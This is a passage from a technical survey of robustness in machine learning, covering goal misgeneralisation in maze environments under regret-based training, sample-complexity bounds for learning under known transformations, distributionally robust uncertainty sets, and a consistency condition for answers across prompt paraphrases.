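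Longer training helped domain randomisation, the average-case method, a little. In the dish world with 0.1 per cent revealing levels, it gradually stopped misgeneralising when trained beyond 200 million steps, as one would expect if more training lowers the tolerance in Theorem 1. The gains were smaller when revealing levels were rarer, and even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Regret-based runs took roughly twice as long for the same amount of policy training, because these methods also have to play through levels just to estimate regret.

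All of them except ACCEL with exact regret also began to misgeneralise when the share of revealing levels was low enough. In the key world, ACCEL with the estimated maximum did worse than domain randomisation. A policy rarely achieves a high return there by chance when chests are scarce, so the best return seen so far was below what was possible, and the adversary missed the levels that mattered. In the corner world, even the more successful policies handled particular cheese positions badly.

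When the training mixture contained no revealing levels, the main versions of both regret-based methods had none to select or copy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to a random square, or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version filled its store with revealing levels and avoided the wrong goal. The edits could create these levels because the researchers had allowed them to change the one feature of the maze that separated the two goals.

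## Guarantees when the transformations are known

The guarantee for minimax expected regret assumes that expected returns are known, but a developer has only a finite sample of tasks. A model that handles every wording of those tasks may still fail on new ones. Montasser and colleagues worked out how many examples are enough when the learner knows all the transformations in advance. Their results apply to classifiers with two possible labels and an adversary that chooses one transformation and applies it to all inputs.

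### The sample bound

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the unknown distribution of labelled examples $(x,y)$, and let the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of predictors that training can choose from. No transformation in the collection $\mathcal{T}$ changes the correct label. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,\tau)$ for the probability that predictor $h$ gives the wrong label to $\tau(x)$, and $\mathrm{err}_S(h,\tau)$ for the share of wrong labels on a training sample $S$ of $n$ examples. The lowest worst-case error that any predictor in the class can achieve is

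$$\mathrm{OPT}_\infty=\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \sup_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,\tau).$$

The learning rule applies the same objective to the sample:

$$\hat h\in\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\ \mathrm{err}_S(h,\tau).$$

How many examples this takes depends on how flexible the class of predictors is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line label every number above a cut-off positive and every other number negative. They can give a single number either label, but they cannot make the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative, so their VC dimension is 1. A class with VC dimension 100 can fit any labels on some set of 100 inputs, so a perfect fit to those inputs is no evidence that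 a predictor will label other inputs correctly.

Here the class that matters is $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$, which contains every rule of the form "transform the input with $\tau$, then apply $h$". Theorem 2.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst-case error of $\hat h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$ if the number of examples is at least

$$n=\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d_{\mathcal{T}}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

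where $d_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the VC dimension of this larger class and $C$ is a constant that is the same for every problem.

The proof begins with a classical result about VC dimension. With this many examples, the sample error and the true error differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every predictor and every transformation at once. Let $h^*$ be a predictor that achieves $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$. Then

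$$\sup_\tau \mathrm{err}_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat h,\tau)\ \le\ \sup_\tau \mathrm{err}_S(\hat h,\tau)+\varepsilon\ \le\ \sup_\tau \mathrm{err}_S(h^*,\tau)+\varepsilon\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT}_\infty+2\varepsilon.$$

The middle inequality holds because the learner chose $\hat h$ to have the lowest worst-case error on the sample. The other two replace a true error with a sample error, or the reverse, and each replacement adds $\varepsilon$ to the bound. Using $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ gives the theorem. This requires four times as many examples, and the theorem's constant includes this factor.

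### A finite list of transformations

For a finite class the constants are easy to work out. Suppose there are $N$ predictors and $k$ transformations. For one predictor under one transformation, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the sample error misses the true error by more than $\varepsilon$: it is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The union bound adds these probabilities over all $Nk$ pairs. Their sum is at most $\delta$ when

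$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln N+\ln k+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A list of $k$ transformations adds only $\ln k/(2\varepsilon^2)$ to the number of examples needed. At a tolerance of 0.05, 1,000 transformations add $\ln(1000)/(2\times0.05^2)$, or about 1,382 examples. With a million predictors and $\delta=0.05$, the total rises from 3,501 to 4,883, and making the list ten times longer adds about 460 more. The tolerance is the accuracy of each error estimate, so the chosen predictor's error may be up to 0.1 above the optimum. Bringing it within 0.05 takes four times as many examples, about 5,500 of them due to the transformations.

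The same pattern holds for an infinite class. A list of $k$ transformations can multiply the number of ways the class labels a given set of inputs by at most $k$. Montasser and colleagues use this to derive $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})=O(\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})+\log k)$.

The learner needs few examples because it can apply all 1,000 transformations to each one. If it had to collect examples from $k$ separate distributions, the number would grow in proportion to $k$. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, studied this problem with a bounded amount of noise in the labels, where a single distribution requires only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples. They found that $k$ distributions require on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, unless the learner treats each distribution separately. With $k=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$,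 that is 400,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. The reduction in examples therefore comes from knowing the transformations, not from the worst-case objective.

If the adversary picks a transformation separately for each input, the sample size for a finite class no longer depends on $k$. An example counts as an error if any transformation makes the predictor fail, so each predictor has a single yes-or-no outcome per example, and the union bound covers only the $N$ predictors. But the learner then approaches the lowest per-input worst-case error in the class, which can be much higher than $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$.

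### When transformations make learning harder

When the collection of transformations is large or infinite, $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ can be far more flexible than $\mathcal{H}$. Theorem 2.2 shows this with a construction that works at any size. With 300 points, for example, the construction has one transformation and one predictor for every choice of 100 points. The transformation moves all 300 points to new places that no other transformation uses. The predictor labels the moved copies of the 100 chosen points negative and everything else positive. The predictors have VC dimension 1, but composing them with the transformations raises it to at least 100.

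Let every correct label be positive, and spread the data evenly over 200 of the points. The predictor that belongs to the other 100 points makes no mistakes under any transformation. After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most half of the 200 points, and it must guess which 100 of the unseen points never occur. On average, at least half of its guesses are wrong, so the predictor it picks has an expected error of at least 25 per cent under the corresponding transformation. In general, a learner that must return a member of $\mathcal{H}$ can need a number of examples proportional to $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})$. This agrees with the bound for finite lists because, although the construction uses a very large number of transformations, the natural logarithm of that number is only about 188.

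The restriction to members of $\mathcal{H}$ matters much here because it excludes the rule that always answers "positive", which would make no mistakes. Montasser and colleagues left open whether learners without this restriction do better in general. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) gives a largely positive answer for the adversary who chooses separately for each input. The method draws many random resamples of the training data, finds a predictor with the lowest worst-case error on each, and combines these predictors by vote. If some predictor in the class is right on every example under every allowed change, the error of the vote is of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the original class. This bound does not depend on the number of allowed changes, and the best earlier bound was exponential in $d$.

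Voting helps because, although each predictor may fail on some transformed version of almost every input, different predictors seldom fail on the same version, so a single transformation rarely makes half of them wrong. The result also covers an adversary who uses one transformation for all inputs, since that adversary can never cause more errors than one who chooses a transformation for each input.

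This method can require a lot of computation, because the number of resamples is of the order of the dual VC dimension, a related measure that can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. Montasser also proves that, for some classes, any learner that calls the same training routine fewer times than this can fail, however many examples it has. A developer of large language models can't train that many models, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over free-form answers.

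### Linear transformations

Some infinite collections cost nothing extra. Suppose every predictor first multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ and then applies some function $f$, and suppose the class allows any matrix. If $\tau$ is linear, it is also multiplication by a matrix, $M$, and

$$f\big(W(Mx)\big)=f\big((WM)x\big).$$

Applying a linear map $M$ to the input and then predicting with the matrix $W$ is the same as predicting with the matrix $WM$, which the class already contains. So $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T})\le\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$, even if the collection of transformations $\mathcal{T}$ contains every linear map. Rotating an image, shifting it and masking part of it are linear in the pixel values.

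Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks and Transformers, the architecture of current language models, among the models covered. The proof as given does not quite cover them, because it works only if the first layer can be any matrix. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, and a Transformer converts every token (a word or piece of a word) with the same table, so $WM$ may be a matrix the network cannot represent.

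### One predictor that is right under every transformation

If $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty=0$ and some predictor in the class achieves it, one run of ERM on the fully augmented sample is enough. Augmentation and worst-case training then have the same solutions, namely the predictors in the class that make no errors on any transformed copy of a training example.

Fewer examples are also needed, because the bound now divides by $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. In the finite case, a predictor whose error under some transformation exceeds $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right under that transformation with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. By the union bound, $\ln(Nk/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to rule out every such predictor with probability at least $1-\delta$. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the list of 1,000 transformations now adds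 138 examples instead of 1,382.

An average error close to zero does not give the same guarantee as an average of exactly zero. With $k$ equally weighted transformations, the worst error can be up to $k$ times the average, so an average error of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 templates is compatible with complete failure on one of them. The guarantee also requires the augmented sample to contain every transformation. Bouyahia and colleagues note that augmentation in practice usually draws a finite set from a much larger collection, which only approximates the average over the whole collection.

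When the collection of transformations is infinite, ERM can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong under every transformation left out of training. Montasser and colleagues give the example of a single input, the number 5, with a negative label, and transformations that add 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ERM is trained only on shifts up to 50, it may return a threshold just above 55, which misclassifies the input under every larger shift.

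A developer who cannot list every transformation can still sample them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) analyses a learner that sees randomly drawn data distributions, called domains, and minimises the highest error among them. Here, each domain is the data under one transformation. If some predictor's error is below a chosen threshold by a margin in every domain, the share of domains where the learned predictor's error exceeds the threshold shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number sampled. The guarantee covers most transformations, weighted by how likely they are to be drawn, so the error can still exceed the threshold on a rare one.

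Augmentation can do harm if no predictor in the class is right under every transformation. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, describe photographs in which land birds always appear against land and water birds against water. The class has only two predictors, and both look only at the background. One predicts a land bird on land and a water bird on water, and the other predicts the reverse. On the original photographs, ERM needs just one example to find the right predictor. After augmentation with swapped backgrounds, each predictor is wrong on half of the images, and ERM has no basis for choosing between them. Worst-case training does no better, because each predictor is wrong on every image under one of the two transformations. Therefore $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty=1$, and a guarantee of error close to $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$ is useless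 because any predictor satisfies it.

### A game between ERM and an adversary

When no predictor is perfect, the one with the lowest average error may not have the lowest worst-case error, as with models A and B. In a simpler example from Dwork and colleagues, one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. ERM on the pooled data selects the second predictor because its average error is lower, at 0.25, even though its worst-case error is higher, at 0.5.

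Many developers have a routine for ERM but none for the worst-case rule. Montasser and colleagues show how to get from one to the other by a repeated game, for a finite list of transformations. The adversary holds a weight for each transformation, and the weights start out equal. In round $r$, ERM returns a predictor $h_r$ with a low average error under the current weights. The adversary then updates them by a method called multiplicative weights:

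$$Q_{r+1}(\tau)\ \propto\ Q_r(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathrm{err}_S(h_r,\tau)\big).$$

Transformations that caused more errors gain weight at a rate set by the constant $\eta$. After $R=8\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the final predictor picks one of $h_1,\dots,h_R$ at random for each prediction.

Consider the game with the steady and uneven predictors and two transformations, where the uneven predictor fails half the time under the second. Setting $\varepsilon=0.05$ also makes $\eta=0.05$. ERM returns the uneven predictor for the first 17 rounds. By then the second transformation's weight is above 0.6, so the uneven predictor's weighted error is more than $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, which is higher than the steady predictor's. From round 18 ERM returns the steady predictor, and the weights stop changing because its errors under the two transformations are equal. A random choice among the predictors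 from all 2,219 rounds has a worst-case error of 0.302, compared with the best possible 0.300.

In the general proof, multiplicative weights guarantee that the error under any single transformation, averaged over the rounds, is at most slightly above the average weighted error. ERM keeps the weighted error in every round at or below about $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$, because it can choose the best worst-case predictor, whose weighted average error cannot exceed its maximum error. The averaged error under every transformation is therefore at most slightly above $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$, and with as many examples as Theorem 2.1 requires, this also holds for new data.

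For 1,000 transformations and the same tolerance, the formula gives 22,105 rounds, each requiring a run of ERM. This is feasible for small models, but not for a language model. The random choice is also inconvenient, and *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that, for arbitrary collections of distributions, turning such a choice into one fixed predictor is computationally hard in general, even when ERM is easy. Training procedures for large networks instead adjust one model slightly each round, and this theorem does not cover them.

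### Uncertain or noisy transformations

A developer who is unsure which transformations matter may want to include many. The worst-case rule then performs badly if there is even one under which no predictor does well, since every predictor has the same high worst-case error, like the 49 per cent shared by the three models in the earlier example. Montasser and colleagues propose choosing the predictor whose sample error is at most $\varepsilon$ under as many transformations as possible. If some predictor in the class has a true error of at most 1 per cent under $k$ transformations, then with $\varepsilon=0.03$ and enough examples, the chosen predictor has a true error of at most 9 per cent under at least $k$ transformations. In the three-model example, this rule must return the first model, which has an error of 1 per cent under two of the three transformations.

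The rule drops transformations that do not fit, and these may include one that represents how a minority of users write. A developer can give such a transformation more weight in the count, and can see from the sample errors which transformations the predictor handles badly.

*Robust Online Learning* (2026) deals with another kind of uncertainty, in which the true set of allowed changes is one of a finite family of candidate sets. The learner predicts one example after another, and some predictor is right under every change in the true set. Not knowing the true set adds a number of mistakes that grows only logarithmically with the size of the family.

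Some transformations may also be so noisy that no predictor does well under them. Suppose one predictor has errors of 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 under four transformations, and another has an error of 1/2 under all four. Both have a worst-case error of 1/2, although the first is better under three of the transformations. If we instead measure regret, by subtracting the lowest achievable error under each transformation, the first predictor has zero regret under all four and is preferred. Montasser and colleagues prove a sample bound of the same order for worst-case regret. They also adapt the game to this objective, using one extra run of ERM per transformation to estimate the lowest achievable error.

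### How far the guarantees reach language models

Paraphrasing is not a linear map of the input. A paraphrase can change a prompt's length and the order of its parts, and which word it replaces depends on the other words. The result that linear transformations add nothing to the bound therefore does not apply. The bound for finite lists still applies because it holds for any transformations, so a pool of 1,000 templates or rewriting rules adds only the logarithmic term.

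One could try to cover all paraphrases at once by allowing every rewrite that a second neural network could compute. For feed-forward networks, Montasser and colleagues bound the VC dimension by treating the rewriter and the predictor as one deeper network. However, the allowed rewrites include some that remove the question. One of them might turn every prompt into the same text, and if the two labels are equally common, no predictor can then have a worst-case error below 50 per cent.

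The larger difficulty is the size of $\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})$. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) analyse Transformers with a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different positions. With $L$ layers, $W$ parameters and inputs of $T$ tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order $LW\log(TW)$. For a fairly small language model with 20 layers, a billion parameters and prompts of 1,000 tokens, that is about $5.5\times10^{11}$. At a tolerance of 0.05, Theorem 2.1 would then require more than 200 trillion labelled tasks, even ignoring the constant. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound on the VC dimension, so calculating it more precisely would not help much. The bound in Theorem 2.1 is so large because it must hold for every possible distribution of data, including ones much harder to learn than real text.

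Bounds like this are often vacuous for language models, meaning they allow an error no better than guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the number of parameters. Other approaches give better bounds, but these are still loose. The bound in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features that a model uses internally instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it limits the loss to 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), earlier non-vacuous bounds for large language models apply to compressed versions and may not hold for the originals. All these bounds are for ordinary average loss, and none adds a guarantee against rewording.

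The finite calculation is still useful for testing. After training there is only one predictor, so $N=1$ and the size of the network no longer matters. A sample of 2,120 tasks not used in training is enough to estimate the error under each of 1,000 templates to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence that all the estimates are this accurate. Estimating the error under each task's worst template, averaged over tasks, takes only 738 tasks, but in both cases the developer must run the model on every task in every template. These estimates measure how robust a finished model is, but they don't show how to train a better one.

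Theorem 2.1 also guarantees only a worst-case error close to $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$. If the best available model is wrong 40 per cent of the time under its worst template, the trained model could still be wrong 45 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that training finds the predictor with the lowest worst-case error on the sample, which nobody can ensure for a large neural network.

These guarantees cover transformations in the collection. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) study what a learner can achieve on a new distribution without assuming anything about how it relates to the $k$ training distributions. Their learner discards every predictor that does badly on any of the $k$, then aims to do about as well on the new distribution as the worst remaining predictor. The guarantee therefore permits complete failure if a remaining predictor fails completely on the new distribution.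 Achieving it can still require a number of examples proportional to $k$ times the VC dimension. The factor $k$ disappears if the comparison also includes predictors that fail on 1 per cent of the training distributions, but the worst predictor in this larger set may do even worse on the new distribution.

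## What must be assumed about prompts not seen in training

A guarantee for the transformations in a pool is of limited use if people phrase requests in ways the pool lacks. A developer can try to extend the guarantee by choosing an uncertainty set that contains the missing phrasings, or can assume something about how the model's behaviour on those phrasings relates to its behaviour on the ones in the pool.

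### Which uncertainty sets contain unseen prompts

The common uncertainty sets differ greatly in this respect.

| Uncertainty set | Unseen prompts it contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) or Pearson chi-square ball around the sample | None | Only changes the weights of sampled prompts |
| Total variation or reverse KL ball, without further restrictions | Any text, up to a fixed total probability | Ignores meaning |
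| Wasserstein ball | Any text, with less probability the farther it is from the sample | Depends on the measure of distance |
| Mixtures of groups (group DRO) | New examples from the listed groups | No new group |
| Transformations | Whatever the rules or the paraphrase generator can produce | Misses everything else |
| Embedding ball | Vectors close to the original prompt's | Many correspond to no text |

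The first two rows are both examples of f-divergences. These measure how far a distribution $Q$ is from the sample distribution $\hat P$ by averaging a convex function $\phi$ of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$D_\phi(Q,\hat P)=\sum_z \hat P(z)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{\hat P(z)}\right).$$

For a prompt outside the sample, $\hat P(z)$ is zero, so the ratio is undefined. By convention, the term is then $Q(z)$ times the slope that $\phi$ approaches as the ratio grows. Kuhn and colleagues list this slope for the common divergences, and it is infinite for KL and Pearson chi-square. With either divergence, giving an unseen prompt any probability makes the divergence infinite, so a ball of any finite radius only reweights the sample. In the worked example with models A and B, the fourth phrasing would have zero weight however large the ball. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) chooses an instruction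 using a KL ball around the evaluation distribution, which guards against a different mix of evaluation examples.

The slope is finite for total variation and for reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions in the formula. A distribution in a total variation ball of radius $r$ can put probability up to $r$ on unseen prompts, and one in a reverse KL ball can put up to $1-e^{-r}$ on them, or about 0.095 when $r=0.1$. However, much of the DRO literature restricts $Q$ to outcomes with positive probability under $\hat P$, in which case these two sets also allow only reweighting of the training prompts.

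Dropping the restriction does not help much with phrasings. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that, with reverse KL, the amount of probability that can move does not depend on how extreme its destination is. The same holds for total variation. The adversary can therefore choose any string of text, including an unanswerable question. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and every available model has a loss of 1 on some string. The adversary in a total variation ball then moves probability $r$ to such a string, which adds $r$ to every model's worst-case loss. The rest of the worst-case loss depends only on sampled prompts, so the unseen ones do not affect the choice of model.

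A Wasserstein ball does account for where probability moves. The Wasserstein distance between $\hat P$ and $Q$ is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved, over all ways of turning $\hat P$ into $Q$. According to *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), a ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give some probability to any chosen outcome. With radius $r$, at most $r/d$ of the probability can reach a prompt at distance $d$ from the sample.

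This is useful only if the distance reflects meaning. Suppose the distance counts changed words and $r=0.1$. Deleting "not" from "Which of these drugs is not safe?" reverses the question but changes only one word, so the adversary may make such a change to 10 per cent of prompts. It may replace at most 1 per cent of prompts with faithful paraphrases that change ten words.

The definition that Kuhn and colleagues use allows the cost of a move to be infinite. If moves between phrasings of the same task have zero cost and all other moves have infinite cost, the ball contains exactly the distributions that reword the sampled tasks without replacing any of them. The adversary then picks the worst phrasing of each task, which is the per-task objective of Tang and colleagues applied to a sample. This choice of costs removes the need for a distance, but someone has to decide which prompts belong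 to the same task.

### Groups, paraphrase generators and embeddings

If each group in group DRO is one template, the uncertainty set includes new questions in the listed templates but no new template. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes robust optimisation as interpolation between training environments, because minimising the highest error among them amounts to minimising some weighted average of their errors. That average does not include environments outside the list. The same work distinguishes the goal of robustness from the method of robust optimisation, and warns that robustness in training does not in general imply robustness in use.

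*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) goes beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. If two templates have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, any ordinary mixture of them has a loss between those values. If weights can go down to −1 but must still add up to one, the worst combination has a loss of $2\times0.3-0.1=0.5$. When the two losses are equal, the extra weights change nothing, so the method favours models that do equally well on all templates. But some of these combinations would give examples negative probabilities, so they do not describe any real population of prompts. The method protects against a new template only if the loss on that template lies within the extrapolated range, which has to be assumed.

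Sets built from transformations can contain prompts that nobody wrote down beforehand, but which prompts they actually contain depends on the program that produces the rewordings. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) search for an instruction that still works after paraphrasing. Their formal definition has the adversary consider every prompt within some semantic distance of the current one, but in their algorithm a language model generates a few candidates and the adversary takes the worst. For an instruction to a "helpful counting assistant", the candidates replace "helpful" with "supportive" and "count" with "tally", and keep the order of the instructions. Because the candidates are only a few random draws, they will usually miss a rare kind of rewording. A kind that the generator never produces is outside the set, even if the formal definition includes it.

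A second version of the algorithm edits sensitive parts of the instruction less often than the rest. This makes a rewrite less likely to change the task, but the adversary then tries fewer edits in the parts where rewording does the most damage.

The embedding adversary of Tang and colleagues adds a vector $\delta$ to the numerical representation of the instruction instead of rewriting its text, and limits the length of $\delta$. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not correspond to any sequence of words. It is at least as important that many real paraphrases lie outside the range that the limit allows. A paraphrase with more or fewer tokens than the original has a representation of a different size, so adding $\delta$ cannot produce it.

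Even replacing one word may move an instruction outside the ball, whose radius in their experiments is 10 per cent of the median norm (length) of the instruction embedding. If all token vectors have the same length and the vectors of different words are at right angles, replacing one word moves its vector by $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, times that length. The norm of a whole instruction of $n$ tokens is $\sqrt n$ times the same length, so the replacement fits inside the ball only if $0.1\sqrt n\ge\sqrt2$, which requires at least 200 tokens. This calculation is rough because vectors of related words are often closer together, but it suggests that the ball around a short instruction may contain no text except the original. Training against such an adversary could still make a model more robust to real rewording, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

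### Consistent answers across a pool

For a pool of transformations that preserve the task, Tang and colleagues propose an invariance condition, which they call C2. Fix a task $x$, and let $\rho_x$ be the coverage distribution, which must give positive probability to at least two transformations in the pool. For each transformation $\tau$, the model responds to $\tau(x)$ and a program extracts the answer from the place that the prompt specifies. The extracted answers have some distribution $P_\tau$, in which "no answer found" is one of the possible values. C2 requires that

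$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2\sim\rho_x}\big[D(P_{\tau_1}\,\|\,P_{\tau_2})\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ can be the KL divergence. In words, if training draws two phrasings at random, the answers to them have nearly the same distribution on average. The condition does not restrict the reasoning or the format, only the extracted answers.

If answers barely change between phrasings, rewards barely change either, and part of Proposition B.10 makes this precise. Suppose the reward depends only on the extracted answer, in the same way for every phrasing. Let $m_\tau$ be the expected reward under $\tau$, and let $\Delta_R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. For any two phrasings,

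$$|m_{\tau_1}-m_{\tau_2}|\ \le\ \Delta_R\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{\tau_1},P_{\tau_2})\ \le\ \Delta_R\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P_{\tau_1}\,\|\,P_{\tau_2})}.$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The first inequality holds because the average of a quantity with range $\Delta_R$ can change by at most $\Delta_R$ times that distance. The second is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. Now average over pairs of phrasings. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so

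$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2\sim\rho_x}|m_{\tau_1}-m_{\tau_2}|\ \le\ \Delta_R\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

With an average divergence of 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a reward range of 1, the average difference is at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$.

The bound needs an extra term if the reward also depends on the rest of the response. Tang and colleagues train with a reward whose main part is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 if the program finds no answer, so its range is 2. They add a second score between 0 and 1, weighted by 0.01, which does not depend only on the extracted answer. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the average difference in their reward is therefore at most $0.2+0.01=0.21$.

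The bound limits an average over pairs, so one phrasing can be much worse than the rest without raising the average much. Take 100 equally likely phrasings of a question with two possible answers. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time under 99 of them and 30 per cent of the time under the last. About 2 per cent of pairs combine the bad phrasing with another. The divergence for such a pair is 0.79 or 1.03 nats, depending on the order, so the average over all pairs is only 0.018. The model satisfies C2 with $\varepsilon=0.02$, but anyone who uses the bad phrasing gets the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time.

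A smaller pool gives more protection. If the pool has two or more phrasings of probability $w$, the average includes each pair of them in both orders, each with weight $w^2$. The smaller of the two divergences is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(2w^2)$, and Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|m_{\tau_1}-m_{\tau_2}|\ \le\ \Delta_R\,\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2w}.$$

With five equally likely phrasings, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a reward range of 1, no two phrasings can differ in reward by more than 0.35. With 100 phrasings, the formula gives a limit of about 7, which is useless because it exceeds the whole range. Tang and colleagues note that protecting each phrasing requires a stronger condition, that the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair. With the same $\varepsilon$, no two phrasings can then differ by more than 0.1, however many there are.

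### When the condition excludes the wrong policy

Average reward could not separate two policies from the earlier non-identifiability proof. One always puts its answer in a box, and the other follows the requested format, including that of an unseen template $\tau_B$. Another part of Proposition B.10 shows when C2 excludes the policy that always uses a box. Suppose the coverage distribution gives probability $w_{\mathrm{tr}}$ to a template that requests a box and $w_B$ to $\tau_B$. The extracted answer is always correct under the first template, and under $\tau_B$ the program never finds an answer. The total variation distance between these two outcomes is 1, so by Pinsker's inequality their divergence is at least 2. The average in C2 is therefore at least $2w_{\mathrm{tr}}w_B$, and the policy violates C2 whenever $\varepsilon < 2w_{\mathrm{tr}}w_B$. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, C2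 excludes the policy for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.32.

The exclusion is even stronger for the KL divergence, because the divergence between two outcomes with nothing in common is infinite. A real language model gives every response some small probability, so the divergence is large but finite. The policy that follows instructions has zero divergence for every pair, so it satisfies C2 for any $\varepsilon$.

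All this requires $w_B$ to be positive, so training must include the template that caused the problem. Average reward then also favours the policy that follows instructions, by $w_B\Delta_R$. C2 adds a clearer signal when $w_B$ is small and ignoring the format hardly lowers the average reward. If training does not cover $\tau_B$, both policies satisfy C2 perfectly.

During training, Tang and colleagues penalise differences between the model's next-token probabilities under an original prompt and under one with a shifted embedding. This penalty does not enforce C2 directly. They describe it as a practical substitute that certifies nothing about extracted answers, and they leave open whether reducing it also reduces the divergence in C2.

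### From the pool to the prompts people use

Proposition B.11 relates a policy's reward on the pool to its reward in use. Let $P_{\mathrm{test}}$ be the distribution of transformations met in use. The coverage gap is

$$\eta=\mathrm{TV}(P_{\mathrm{test}},\rho_x),$$

and for any policy $\pi$, with $\mathcal R$ for its expected reward on the task,

$$\big|\mathcal R(\pi,P_{\mathrm{test}})-\mathcal R(\pi,\rho_x)\big|\le\Delta_R\,\eta.$$

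To see why, we can turn the coverage distribution into the distribution met in use by moving probability between transformations. The smallest total amount we have to move is $\eta$. Each unit moved changes the average reward by at most the full range $\Delta_R$, so moving $\eta$ changes it by at most $\Delta_R\eta$.

Suppose 30 per cent of the prompts in use have phrasings outside the pool, and the other 70 per cent have the same proportions as the pool. The coverage gap is then 0.3, so the mean reward in use can differ from the mean on the pool by up to 0.3 of the reward range. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a model scores 0.92 on the pool, this bound allows a score in use as low as 0.62. The actual minimum is slightly higher, because the covered prompts contribute $0.7\times0.92=0.644$. The uncovered prompts add between 0 and 0.3, so the score in use lies between 0.644 and 0.944.

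The bound cannot be improved in general. Tang and colleagues construct a case that reaches it, which with particular numbers looks like this.

| Transformation | Probability in training | Probability in use | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $\tau_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\tau_3$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The coverage gap is 0.3. The policy's mean reward falls from 1 in training to 0.7 in use, which is the largest drop the transfer bound allows. The policy gives identical answers under $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, so it satisfies C2 with $\varepsilon=0$, but this perfect consistency inside the pool does not tighten the bound.

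The coverage gap also includes shifts within the pool. If training uses five templates equally often and people use one of them 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the gap is 0.4 although every template is in the pool. Worst-case training deals with this kind of shift, because a model whose expected reward is at least $v$ under every phrasing in the pool also has an expected reward of at least $v$ under any mixture of them. Only prompts outside the pool can then bring the expected reward below $v$. If a share $s$ of prompts in use are outside the pool and rewards are between 0 and 1, the expected reward in use is at least $(1-s)v$, which is 0.63 for $v=0.9$ and $s=0.3$.

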